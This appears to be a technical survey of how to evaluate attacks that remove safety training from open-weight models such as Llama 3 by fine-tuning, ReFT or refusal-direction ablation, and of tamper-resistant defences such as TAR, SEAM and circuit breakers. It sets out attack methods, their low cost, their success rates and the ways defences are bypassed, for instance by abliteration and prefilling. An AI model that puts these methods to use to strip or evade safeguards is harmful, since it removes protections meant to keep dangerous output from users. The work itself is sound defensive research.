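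In the 2026 study, Young cites two experiments in which attacks made models much more willing to comply with unsafe requests without making them much more skilled. In one, removing a single direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In the other, models with their refusals removed agreed to insert vulnerabilities into code, but their size limited how often they succeeded. Neither experiment tests whether WMDP scores predict success at such tasks. That would require scoring several models on both WMDP and the tasks and checking whether the models rank in the same order.

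The most direct measurement would use realistic dangerous requests with answers written by experts. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark and warn that publishing one could be a security risk. FAR.AI's summary of the project, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, adds that the project's small datasets may not fully reveal what a model can do. Nikolić and colleagues suggest, as a partial solution, that developers give researchers versions of their models without safety training, along with harmful tasks that can be scored reliably. Cybersecurity is the easiest place to start because a program can check whether an exploit works in a closed test environment.

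### Divergence from the original model

Benchmarks cover only the abilities that someone thought to test. A broader check is how far the modified model's predictions have moved from the original's on harmless prompts, where an ideal attack would change nothing. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which some training methods also use as a penalty. For one token it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

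where $P(i)$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $i$, and $Q(i)$ is the modified model's. Suppose the original begins its answer to a harmless question with one of three words, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the modified model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Then

$$0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.3 \log\frac{0.3}{0.4} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.023$$

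In the 2025 study, Young averaged this quantity over 100 harmless prompts, using only the first token of each answer. Young treats values below 0.1 as excellent preservation and values above 1 as a sign of substantial change. Llama 3.1 8B had a value of 0.056 after the search-based edit.

That figure sounds reassuring, but the same study shows how little it guarantees. These are the results of the search-based tool on the three benchmarked models:

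| Model | First-token KL divergence | Change in GSM8K score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.043 | −4.5 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.248 | −18.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.317 | −0.2 |

The model whose predictions changed most lost almost nothing, while the one with "excellent preservation" probably lost a few points.

A seriously damaged model can still have a low first-token divergence, because this measures only one position in the answer. The first word of a mathematics solution is often something like "To" or "First", which even a badly damaged model can get right. The errors come later and accumulate. Suppose a solution takes 100 tokens and any wrong token ruins it. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.999 completes the solution 90% of the time. If an edit lowers that probability to 0.99, the rate drops to 37%. The divergence would be only about 0.007 per token, assuming a single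 wrong alternative, and could be zero at the first token.

A high value can also be harmless because KL divergence measures change of any kind. A model that starts its answers with different but equally good wording will have a high value without having lost any ability.

Young's 2026 study tested a longer measure as well. It takes the answers that the original model gave to 350 harmless prompts and calculates how much less likely the modified model finds them:

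$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\Big[\log p_{\text{orig}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{mod}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the original model's answer to prompt $x$. Across 56 modified models, this full-answer measure had a correlation of −0.48 with the change in benchmark scores, so models that had moved further tended to lose more. First-token divergence had a correlation of −0.03, effectively zero. The comparison is slightly biased against the first-token measure, because Young had selected models with a first-token divergence of at most 0.1, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to see. But that limit did not prevent large losses, since the Gemma model that lost 53 points on the programming test was within it.

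First-token divergence is useful for discarding bad edits quickly, because it takes one short calculation per prompt. It is weaker evidence when the attacker's tool has searched for edits that keep it low, since the search may have found edits that change the model's output little at the first token but a great deal afterwards. An evaluator who can run only one more check should use a test with long written answers, such as GSM8K, before and after the attack.

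## Comparing the methods on Llama 3

QLoRA, ReFT and directional ablation can each suppress refusals, but success rates from separate papers don't show which works best. In *Badllama 3*, published by Palisade Research in July 2024, Volkov compared all three on Llama 3 8B and 70B, using the same harmful prompts and ability tests. He uses the name Ortho for directional ablation written into the weights. Results recomputed from his tables support his main finding that each method removes most refusals. They are only weak evidence for ranking the methods, and they leave more doubt than he acknowledges about whether the models kept their abilities.

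### What the attacks cost

In the abstract, Volkov says that removing the safety training on a single GPU takes one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B. In the body, he gives 5 and 45 minutes for QLoRA, at a cost of less than $0.50 and $2.50, and says that newer methods take a third to a fifth of that time. This is consistent with the abstract's one minute for the 8B model, but the 70B model should then take 9 to 15 minutes, not 30. He doesn't say which method achieved the shorter times, and he left a chart of computing time by method for a later version.

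The discrepancy matters little to an attacker. At $2.50 for 45 minutes, finishing 15 minutes sooner saves 83 cents.

Volkov also claims that better algorithms cut the computing time for removing safety training from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. He extrapolated the 2022 figure from the 24 GPU-hours that the Alpaca project needed to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters, which scales to about 223 hours for 65 billion. Alpaca taught a base model to follow instructions, so there was no safety training to remove. Volkov also compares models of similar ability rather than similar size. Llama 3 8B scores about as well on MMLU as the original Llama 65B, so part of the reduction comes from training an eighth as many parameters. The trend is probably real, but these figures don't measure how much of it is due to better fine-tuning algorithms.

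### Recomputing the success rates

Volkov gives a success rate for each category of HarmBench, but not the number of prompts. The percentages reveal it. For cybercrime, one rate is 98.51%, and the smallest number of prompts that can produce this figure is 67, with 66 successes. The other cybercrime rates also correspond to whole numbers out of 67. The same reasoning gives these counts of harmful answers, leaving out copyright:

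| Category | Prompts | 8B original | 8B QLoRA | 8B ReFT | 8B Ortho | 70B original | 70B QLoRA | 70B ReFT | 70B Ortho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 56 | 2 | 54 | 54 | 55 | 4 | 54 | 54 | 56 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 12 | 58 | 62 | 63 | 26 | 67 | 54 | 66 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 23 | 2 | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| General harm | 22 | 3 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 2 | 20 | 17 | 20 |
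| Illegal activities | 65 | 2 | 62 | 61 | 59 | 4 | 63 | 62 | 57 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 15 | 63 | 60 | 63 | 26 | 61 | 51 | 63 |
| **Total** | **300** | **34** | **280** | **281** | **282** | **64** | **290** | **260** | **282** |

A confidence interval shows how much a rate could vary if the evaluator had drawn different prompts of the same kind. The textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works poorly near 0% and 100%. For the 25 successes out of 25 on harassment, it gives an interval of zero width, as though 25 prompts had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this:

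$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ the number of prompts, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 25 out of 25, it gives 87% to 100%. For the totals, it gives:

| Model | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.3% (8.2–15.4) | 21.3% (17.1–26.3) |
| QLoRA | 93.3% (89.9–95.6) | 96.7% (94.0–98.2) |
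| ReFT | 93.7% (90.3–95.9) | 86.7% (82.4–90.1) |
| Ortho | 94.0% (90.7–96.2) | 94.0% (90.7–96.2) |

All three methods removed most refusals from both models. On the 8B model, their results differ by at most two prompts out of 300, which is too small a difference to rank them on this test.

On the 70B model, QLoRA succeeds on eight more prompts than Ortho. The two intervals overlap, but because both models answered the same prompts, a better test compares only the prompts where one method succeeded and the other failed. Volkov did not publish the individual answers, but the category counts show the minimum number of such prompts. QLoRA leads by 1, 5 and 6 prompts in three categories and trails by 2 in each of two others, so there are at least 12 prompts on which only QLoRA worked and at least 4 on which only Ortho did. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4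 would occur about 8% of the time, so the result is compatible with no difference between them. Any further disagreements would have to divide equally between the two methods, which would make the evidence for a difference weaker still.

On Llama 3 70B, ReFT failed on 40 prompts, compared with 18 for Ortho and 10 for QLoRA. The gap between ReFT and Ortho is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two methods never failed on the same prompt, which is the assumption least favourable to this conclusion, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Cybercrime and misinformation account for 23 of ReFT's 30 additional failures relative to QLoRA.

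This finding comes from one ReFT model, though, and may not hold for ReFT in general. The intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs. If the success rates of repeated runs of each method had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and a gap of 10 points would not be unusual. The training data may also have differed, since Volkov lists two private datasets for QLoRA and only one of them for ReFT.

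On the copyright prompts, the ReFT models scored far below the unmodified ones. The original 8B reproduced the protected text for 27 of 100 prompts, the QLoRA version for 17, the ReFT version for 2 and the Ortho version for 27. For the 70B, the counts were 33, 32, 1 and 38. The general difficulty of the prompts doesn't explain this gap. ReFT may have damaged the models' recall of long texts, or pushed them towards a style of answer that prevents exact quotation. Either would be a side effect that the success rate on the other 300 prompts doesn't measure.

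### Which prompts were in the test?

The total of 300 conflicts with Volkov's description of the test. He says he left the contextual requests, which come with background text, for future work. That would leave only the 200 standard requests outside copyright, but 300 is the smallest total that fits the percentages. Because 300 is also the number of standard and contextual requests combined, his category results almost certainly include the contextual ones.

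The labels are easy to confuse because HarmBench distributes all 400 text requests in one file. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), a study of how well merged models resist jailbreaks, calls the whole file "standard", but the study's random sample of 50 contained 22 standard, 15 contextual and 13 copyright requests.

Volkov chose HarmBench so that readers could compare his results directly with those of Mazeika and colleagues. He labels his main chart as standard requests only, but if it used the same 300 prompts, its results would not be directly comparable. The contextual requests among them may also have raised the starting rates, since unmodified models comply with them more often. He does not say whether the models received the background text for these requests, which can be too vague to answer harmfully without it.

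Of the 64 harmful answers from the original 70B, 52 were about cybercrime or misinformation. Weak safety training in those areas could explain this, but so could unclear prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten prompts that an earlier study had treated as forbidden political requests. They judged that complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Someone would have to read Llama 3's 52 answers in the same way to tell which explanation is right.

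HarmBench also reserves some prompts for developing attacks. Volkov tested on these as well, reasoning that he had not used HarmBench for fine-tuning. This doesn't cover Ortho, because he tested weights that Arditi and colleagues had made and sent to him privately. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 60 development prompts that are neither about copyright nor based on images. In the worst case, if Arditi and colleagues used all 60 to make the weights and the attack then succeeded on every one, its success rate on the other 240 would still be 92.5%, so contamination of this kind would hardly change the result.

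The borrowed weights cause a bigger problem for the comparison. Volkov ran Ortho himself only to estimate how long it takes, so its running time and success rate come from different models. Arditi and colleagues had also selected their refusal direction from many candidates, while Volkov doesn't say how many configurations of QLoRA or ReFT he tried. Part of the difference between the methods could come from how much each was tuned.

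### Did the models keep their abilities?

Volkov reports "minimal performance degradation" for all three methods. These are his scores, in percent:

| Test | 8B original | 8B QLoRA | 8B ReFT | 8B Ortho | 70B original | 70B QLoRA | 70B ReFT | 70B Ortho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 62.58 | 61.84 | 61.17 | 61.62 | 73.59 | 71.65 | 71.65 | 72.91 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 82.15 | 80.65 | 80.90 | 79.28 | 84.78 | 85.41 | 85.08 | 84.76 |
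| MMLU (knowledge) | 58.04 | 57.47 | 59.34 | 56.00 | 72.25 | 74.26 | 74.26 | 72.84 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 50.06 | 47.53 | 49.54 | 49.50 | 59.87 | 59.37 | 59.56 | 57.92 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 68.21 | 72.70 | 72.47 | 69.72 | 77.51 | 77.96 | 76.84 | 77.49 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 75.95 | 67.64 | 70.41 | 71.41 | 91.57 | 86.99 | 83.84 | 92.46 |

The average over the six tests fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points, depending on the model and method. Some losses were much larger on GSM8K, the only test that requires a written solution. The 8B model lost 8.3 points with QLoRA, which is 10.9% of its original mathematics score and hard to call minimal. The 70B model lost 7.7 points with ReFT.

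These losses may still be due to chance, because the tests were short. Volkov used tinyBenchmarks, which estimates the score on a full benchmark from a small selection of its questions, but he doesn't say how many. With 100 questions, for example, two independent scores near 76% and 68% could differ by about 12 points by chance. With the roughly 1,300 problems of the full GSM8K test, the margin would be about 3.4 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for a loss of 8.3 points. All the versions probably answered the same questions, which would narrow both margins somewhat.

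GSM8K scores fell in five of the six comparisons, but the comparisons aren't independent. The three modified versions of each model are compared with the same original score, so a lucky result for the original would make all three look worse. A real loss is more plausible for fine-tuning because it agrees with other work. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that fine-tuned Llama 3 models wrote worse answers while their multiple-choice scores barely changed, and that orthogonalization did little damage. Arditi and colleagues had themselves measured a GSM8K loss of only 0.4 points for the Ortho version of the 70B.

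In the table, the QLoRA and ReFT versions of the 70B model have identical scores, to two decimal places, on both ARC and MMLU. This could be a coincidence if the tests were short, or someone could have copied a column incorrectly, so the scores need checking.

Volkov planned a second version for 12 August 2024, with reproducible evaluations, his own test of Ortho, better benchmarking of ReFT, and a comparison of answer quality with the original models. Palisade's page for the paper still shows the original abstract and doesn't mention a new version. If none came out, the gaps he identified in the first version remain.

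### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and the measurements must be accurate. They study prompt-based attacks and explicitly exclude attacks on the weights, but neither condition depends on how the attack works.

Their main example is an earlier study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival. For its own method, the study generated 392 answers to each prompt, had a scoring model select the most harmful one, and counted a success if the judge agreed. The rival got one answer per prompt. If each answer has only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is

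$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

The 89% and the 31% therefore measure different things. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B a set of plain harmful questions 50 times each, with a setting that makes answers vary a lot. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had reached 88% on this model, though with a somewhat different judge. Much of an elaborate attack's apparent effectiveness can come from the number of attempts.

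Tampering also allows repeated attempts, because the attacker can try many configurations of the attack before choosing a model. Suppose 5% of a method's configurations work well. If an evaluator tries $k$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one good configuration is $1 - 0.95^k$, which is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 87% for forty. A method tried in one configuration can therefore easily look weaker than an equally good method tried in forty.

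Using the same judge for every method can still give a misleading comparison, because the judge may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen, for example, if the judge flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. Fine-tuning and ablation could produce such a difference if one tends to give answers with disclaimers and the other vague answers. An evaluator should therefore check the judge by hand on answers from each method.

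### The same search for every attack

Hossain, Kowal and their co-authors built TamperBench to deal with unequal tuning, and tested 21 open-weight models with nine attacks. For each pairing of a model with one of the eight fine-tuning attacks, the software runs 40 trials, or 6,720 in total. In each trial, it trains the model with different settings, which a search program chooses using earlier results, and measures the model's StrongREJECT score and its accuracy on 560 MMLU-Pro questions. The researchers then discard every trial in which accuracy fell by more than 10% of its original value, and report the most harmful model that remains.

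Taking the best of 40 trials is reasonable here because a determined attacker would do the same, but luck on the test prompts will slightly inflate the best trial's score.

Other features of the search could make the reported scores too low. The program searches for the settings that produce the most harmful model, and the researchers filter the results for accuracy only afterwards. Many of the 40 trials may therefore produce models that are harmful but too badly damaged to count. When the researchers ran 70 trials of LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B with a larger training set, the best StrongREJECT score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7, although the larger set may also have reduced the model's ability. Letting the program choose among more training algorithms did not help. Forty trials therefore give a good estimate of what a competent attacker can achieve, but not an upper limit.

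The filter is also imprecise because it uses 560 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. Llama 3 8B Instruct originally answered about 45% of the questions correctly, so the 10% limit allows a loss of 4.5 points. Even if the original score were exact, a modified model whose true accuracy had fallen by 6 points would still pass nearly a quarter of the time.

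### Is one ability test enough?

Hossain and colleagues checked whether MMLU-Pro and StrongREJECT can substitute for other tests. They ran a wider set of tests on 48 pairings of six models with eight attacks, and calculated rank correlations between the changes in scores. A rank correlation is 1 if the changes on two tests are in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Change in | Compared with change in | Rank correlation |
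|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | 0.71 |
| StrongREJECT | SafetyGap (biological, chemical and cyber requests) | 0.66 |
| StrongREJECT | Policy-Eval (breaches of usage policies) | 0.54 |
| IFEval | MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.92 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrongREJECT | −0.39 |

The harmfulness tests agree fairly well but aren't interchangeable. Models that became more harmful tended to lose somewhat more ability (correlation −0.39). This correlation is too weak for a test of one to replace a test of the other, so an evaluator needs to measure both harmfulness and ability.

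MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10% in 28 of the 48 cases. Scores on each of four other tests, which cover instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and programming, also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of those 28. Hossain and colleagues take this as support for using MMLU-Pro alone, and it does show that a large fall on MMLU-Pro usually indicates broad damage. But the filter keeps the models without such a fall, and these figures don't show how many of the other 20 had lost their ability in mathematics or programming.

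In Volkov's results for the 70B model, the MMLU score rose by 2 points after both QLoRA and ReFT, but the GSM8K score fell by 4.6 points after QLoRA and 7.7 after ReFT. Young's edited Yi model showed a similar gap between the two tests. The filter would catch cases like these if it included one test with long written answers.

WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test in Dombrowski and colleagues' measure of dangerous capability, was a weak indicator of general damage to the model because its scores moved in the same direction as MMLU-Pro scores but by smaller amounts. This is another reason not to use a WMDP score alone to show that a tampered model still works well.

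### Results for ordinary models

Hossain and colleagues found an effective attack on every model they tested, with a best StrongREJECT score above 0.74 in each case. These are the average scores for six of the attacks:

| Class of attack | Version | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | All weights | 0.82 |
| | LoRA | 0.81 |
| | All weights, examples in French | 0.76 |
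| Jailbreak-tuning | Competing objectives | 0.84 |
| | Backdoor | 0.79 |
| | Style modulation | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning adds fixed jailbreak wording to the fine-tuning examples. The competing-objectives version was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. But its average lead over plain fine-tuning was only 0.02 to 0.03, so an attacker would lose little by using the simpler method. The averages seem to include five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, so the averages for ordinary models are probably a little higher.

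Two more of the nine attacks are harmless fine-tuning, one with all weights and one with LoRA. They raised harmfulness much less, with an average of 0.35 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The ninth, the embedding attack, had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But Hossain and colleagues tested it in only one fixed configuration, because a single run takes seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning run. Each fine-tuning attack used about five times as much computing in total, so the comparison doesn't show that embedding attacks are weaker with equal computing.

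Among ordinary models of this size, the average over the malicious attacks ranged from 0.82 to 0.85 and the score for the strongest attack from 0.86 to 0.90. Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 0.85 and 0.88, is typical. The parts of its average score show what remained of its safety training. After the malicious attacks, it refused 10% of requests on average, and its answers scored 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. The StrongREJECT formula then gives

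$$(1 - 0.10) \times \frac{0.955 + 0.9375}{2} \approx 0.85$$

Most of the distance from a perfect score is due to the remaining refusals, not to low ratings for the answers.

The evidence on Llama 3 70B comes only from harmful LoRA fine-tuning, with 30 trials and a smaller training set. The best score was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B under LoRA. Since a refusal scores zero, this average means the model refused at most 7% of the requests. The larger model was no harder to tamper with, but the two experiments differ too much to show that it was easier. Part of the difference in scores may reflect better writing by the larger model.

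Meta's conversational training did not protect Llama 3 8B from tampering. After the malicious attacks, the Instruct and base versions both refused 10% of requests, and the Instruct version gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. In the Qwen3 family, the conversational versions ended up less harmful than the base versions, with averages of 0.76 and 0.84 at 4 billion parameters, for example. Hossain and colleagues therefore found no general rule about whether post-training makes a model easier or harder to tamper with.

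Small models can also look safer than they are. The smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the 8B base model 0.84, but they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The smallest model scored lower mostly because it gave worse answers.

The choice of judge also affected the scores. The figures above come from GPT-4o mini with the StrongREJECT rubric. With the small fine-tuned Gemma judge that Souly and colleagues also offer, the average for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 0.85 to 0.76. In most comparisons between models, the same model scored higher under both judges, but the 0.09 difference for a single model means that scores from different judges are not directly comparable.

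TamperBench provides the fair procedure that Volkov's comparison lacks, but its nine attacks include only one of his three methods, in the form of LoRA, and leave out ReFT and directional ablation. Neither study can show which method is strongest on Llama 3. Running those two through TamperBench's search, with the same prompts, judge and utility limit, would come much closer to an answer.

### What to report

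Such a comparison would need to define an equal budget. Suppose one QLoRA run takes five minutes and one Ortho run takes one minute. Giving each method 40 trials would favour QLoRA, which would get 200 minutes of computing time to Ortho's 40. Giving each method 200 minutes would favour Ortho, which could then run 200 trials to QLoRA's 40. The most informative result is therefore a curve of each method's best score against the computing time used so far.

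A report should also give the cost of discovering an attack separately from the cost of repeating it, because the two figures describe attackers with different levels of skill. At Volkov's prices, 40 QLoRA trials would cost up to $20 on the 8B model and $100 on the 70B, not counting the cost of scoring each model. Someone who copies the best settings pays for only one run.

Each repeated run needs a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. An evaluator who can't repeat every trial can repeat just the best-scoring configuration a few times and report each result.

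This checklist compares what a report should contain with what the two studies provide:

| Item | What to report | Volkov | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search budget | Configurations tried per method, and the prompts used to choose the winner | Not stated | 40 trials, 30 for the largest models, one configuration for the embedding attack |
| Compute | GPU type and hours, for one run and for the whole search | Times and prices for QLoRA, only a rough range for the other methods | No GPU hours, only the relative cost of the embedding attack |
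| Seeds | Results of repeated runs of the winning configuration | One result per method | One winning trial per attack |
| Intervals | A 95% interval for each rate, and a paired test for each comparison | None | None |
| Utility limit | The largest loss allowed, the tests, and the number of questions | No limit, six short tests | 10% relative loss on 560 MMLU-Pro questions |
| Prompts and judge | Exact subset, answers per prompt, and a hand check for each method | HarmBench, with an unclear subset | StrongREJECT with two judges, and a hand check of ten answers for some models |

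## Testing models built to resist tampering

Meta's safety training on Llama 3 does not survive fine-tuning or ablation, so several groups have tried to build models whose safeguards stay in place after someone alters the weights or activations. Testing such a model is harder than testing an attack. One successful run shows that an attack can work, but a claim of durability covers every attack within its scope, including untried ones.

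### Simulating the attack during training

The best-known defence is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They start with a model that already has a safeguard. The training program repeatedly attacks copies of the model by fine-tuning them on harmful data, measures how unsafe the copies have become, and adjusts the original model accordingly. The objective is

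$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average loss of the attacked copies. When the aim is to preserve refusals, this is the DPO loss, which falls as the attacked model gives refusals more probability relative to harmful answers. The second term protects the model's performance on harmless text, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the terms.

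TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, because working out exactly how each original weight affects the attacked model would take a great deal of computation. For example, a model might have a single weight $w$ and be safe when $w$ is at least 4, with a loss of $(4 - w)^2$ below that. The weight starts at 5, and the simulated attack lowers it by 3, to 2, where the slope of the loss is −4. With a learning rate of 0.5, TAR raises the original weight by 2, to 7. The same attack now ends at 4, which is safe, but a longer attack that lowers the weight by 5 still ends at 2.

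The loss function matters too. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to predict harmful text badly after an attack, it resisted only the attacker's first few steps. The attacker then recovered quickly, so a very short test would have made this version look successful. Training the model to be uncertain about every next token after an attack worked much better.

They used TAR on Llama 3 8B Instruct for two purposes, with very different results. One was to suppress hazardous knowledge. On the biology questions in WMDP, the undefended model scored 70.5%, and the TAR model averaged 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks, where guessing gives 25%. Four other methods ended between 61% and 66%. The other purpose was to preserve refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average ASR on HarmBench was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it, while the score for conversation quality before any attack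 fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. (The paper's text gives 61.7% for TAR, which doesn't match its own table.)

These averages understate what an attacker can do, because an attacker would use whichever attack works best. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks using adapters or unusual learning rates succeeded.

### Making harmful training damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Model*, take a different approach. Their method, SEAM, lets harmful fine-tuning go ahead but tries to make it ruin the model. It compares the gradient of the loss on harmful answers with the gradient of the loss on harmless ones, and trains the model so that the two point in opposite directions:

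$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SD}} = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}},\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

Suppose the gradient of the loss is $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$ on harmful answers and $(1,\ 0)$ on harmless ones, so their cosine similarity is −0.8. If an attacker takes one gradient descent step on the harmful answers with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move by $(0.08,\ -0.06)$. To a first approximation, the loss on harmful answers falls by 0.1, as the attacker wants, but the loss on harmless answers rises by 0.08. After many such updates, the model may comply with every request but no longer do any task well.

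If an evaluation reports only ASR, this outcome would count as a failure of the defence, although SEAM is designed to produce it. The test therefore has to measure utility after the attack, and it needs an attacker who monitors utility and adjusts. Wang, Zhu and Wang tested several adaptive attacks, but they left for future research those that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's capabilities. SEAM also works only through gradients, so there is little reason to expect it to stop an edit that doesn't use them.

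### Changing where refusal sits

Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, train the model until its activations on harmful text are perpendicular to the original model's activations on the same text. This disrupts the computation that would continue a harmful answer. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B Instruct with circuit breakers resisted prompt attacks and kept almost all its conversational quality. After the fine-tuning attacks, however, its average ASR was 84.8%, worse than the undefended model's 72.5%, so resistance to prompt attacks does not show that a model will resist tampering.

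Other defences target directional ablation. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) removes the refusal direction from the activations during training and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. Young cites a result in which this cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. A second defence trains the model on longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over many tokens instead of the first few. According to the work Young cites, ablation then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. A third adds decoy directions to disrupt the calculation that subtracts average activations. It reduced the success rate of an automated weight edit on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 88.7% to 18%.

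All three sets of figures come from the papers that proposed the defences. An attacker who estimates the direction differently, or fine-tunes the model, may bypass these defences entirely. Young also cites a study of one 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved the refusal signal to an earlier layer but left it low-dimensional. An attack that searched only the usual layers would fail on such a model and make the defence look stronger than it was.

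### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal-based defences try to control access to knowledge that the model still has. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering text about dangerous subjects out of the pretraining data makes safeguards resistant to tampering. If the model never learned the material, an attacker who removes its refusals still has to teach it the subject, which requires suitable data and much more training than changing how the model begins its answers.

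Data filtering needs a different test because a filtered model may comply with every request but give confident, wrong answers. Its ASR could then be 100% even if the defence worked perfectly. StrongREJECT scores could also mislead, since StrongREJECT gives higher scores to answers that sound convincing. An evaluator should measure the model's knowledge of the filtered subject before and after an attacker trains it on that subject, and check that related harmless knowledge survived the filtering.

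Only the original developer can filter a model's pretraining data, and only before pretraining, so filtering can't repair the Llama 3 models that Meta has already released. Filtering suits harms that depend on specialised facts, such as those in weapons research, but a model needs no rare knowledge to write a threatening message or a fraudulent email. A user can also paste facts that were filtered out into the prompt.

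### Defended versions of Llama 3 under a common search

Hossain and colleagues included five defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct in TamperBench, where every fine-tuning attack gets the same number of trials. They used weights that the defences' developers had released. The defences were TAR, circuit breakers, CRL (a later variant of circuit breakers), ReFAT, and training against perturbed activations.

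Only TAR clearly lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. CRL reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, which could help developers who fine-tune without malicious intent. Under malicious attacks, CRL's average was 0.85, the same as without a defence. The other defences generally did not reduce harmfulness.

TAR's improvement came with a large drop in capability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the drop was due to formatting, because the model failed to give the letter of an answer in 22% of its responses. But when a language model graded the responses and accepted answers without a letter, the score rose only to 0.24.

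The benchmark's utility limit doesn't penalise a defence for making the model less capable, because the limit is relative to each model's own starting score. After an attack, the undefended Llama 3 must score at least 0.405, while the TAR model must score only 0.162. A defence that only made the model less capable could still lower the harmfulness score, since less capable models give less specific and convincing answers. Every harmfulness result should therefore include the defended model's starting utility.

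TAR's measured benefit also depends on the judge. With the fine-tuned Gemma judge, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. This gap of 0.35 isn't directly comparable with the reduction of 0.12 under the main judge, because the first is an average over attacks and the second is a worst case.

The released weights might not have represented their defences well, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. TAR lowered the average malicious score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. With four other defences, the score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet their average malicious scores were still at least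 0.70.

These runs used the default settings from each defence's paper, which may not suit a new model. CTRL, for example, lowered MMLU-Pro scores, but plain fine-tuning on the same data mixture lowered them just as much, so the data or the settings probably caused the drop, rather than the defence's algorithm.

ReFAT's poor result doesn't contradict the figure that Young cites, either. TamperBench doesn't include directional ablation, which is the attack that ReFAT simulates.

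### Attacks that the defence did not simulate

Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM, two defenses designed to resist fine-tuning, against attacks that involve no training. They used abliteration and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, simple prefilling had only a modest effect, but abliteration was far more successful, especially against SEAM.

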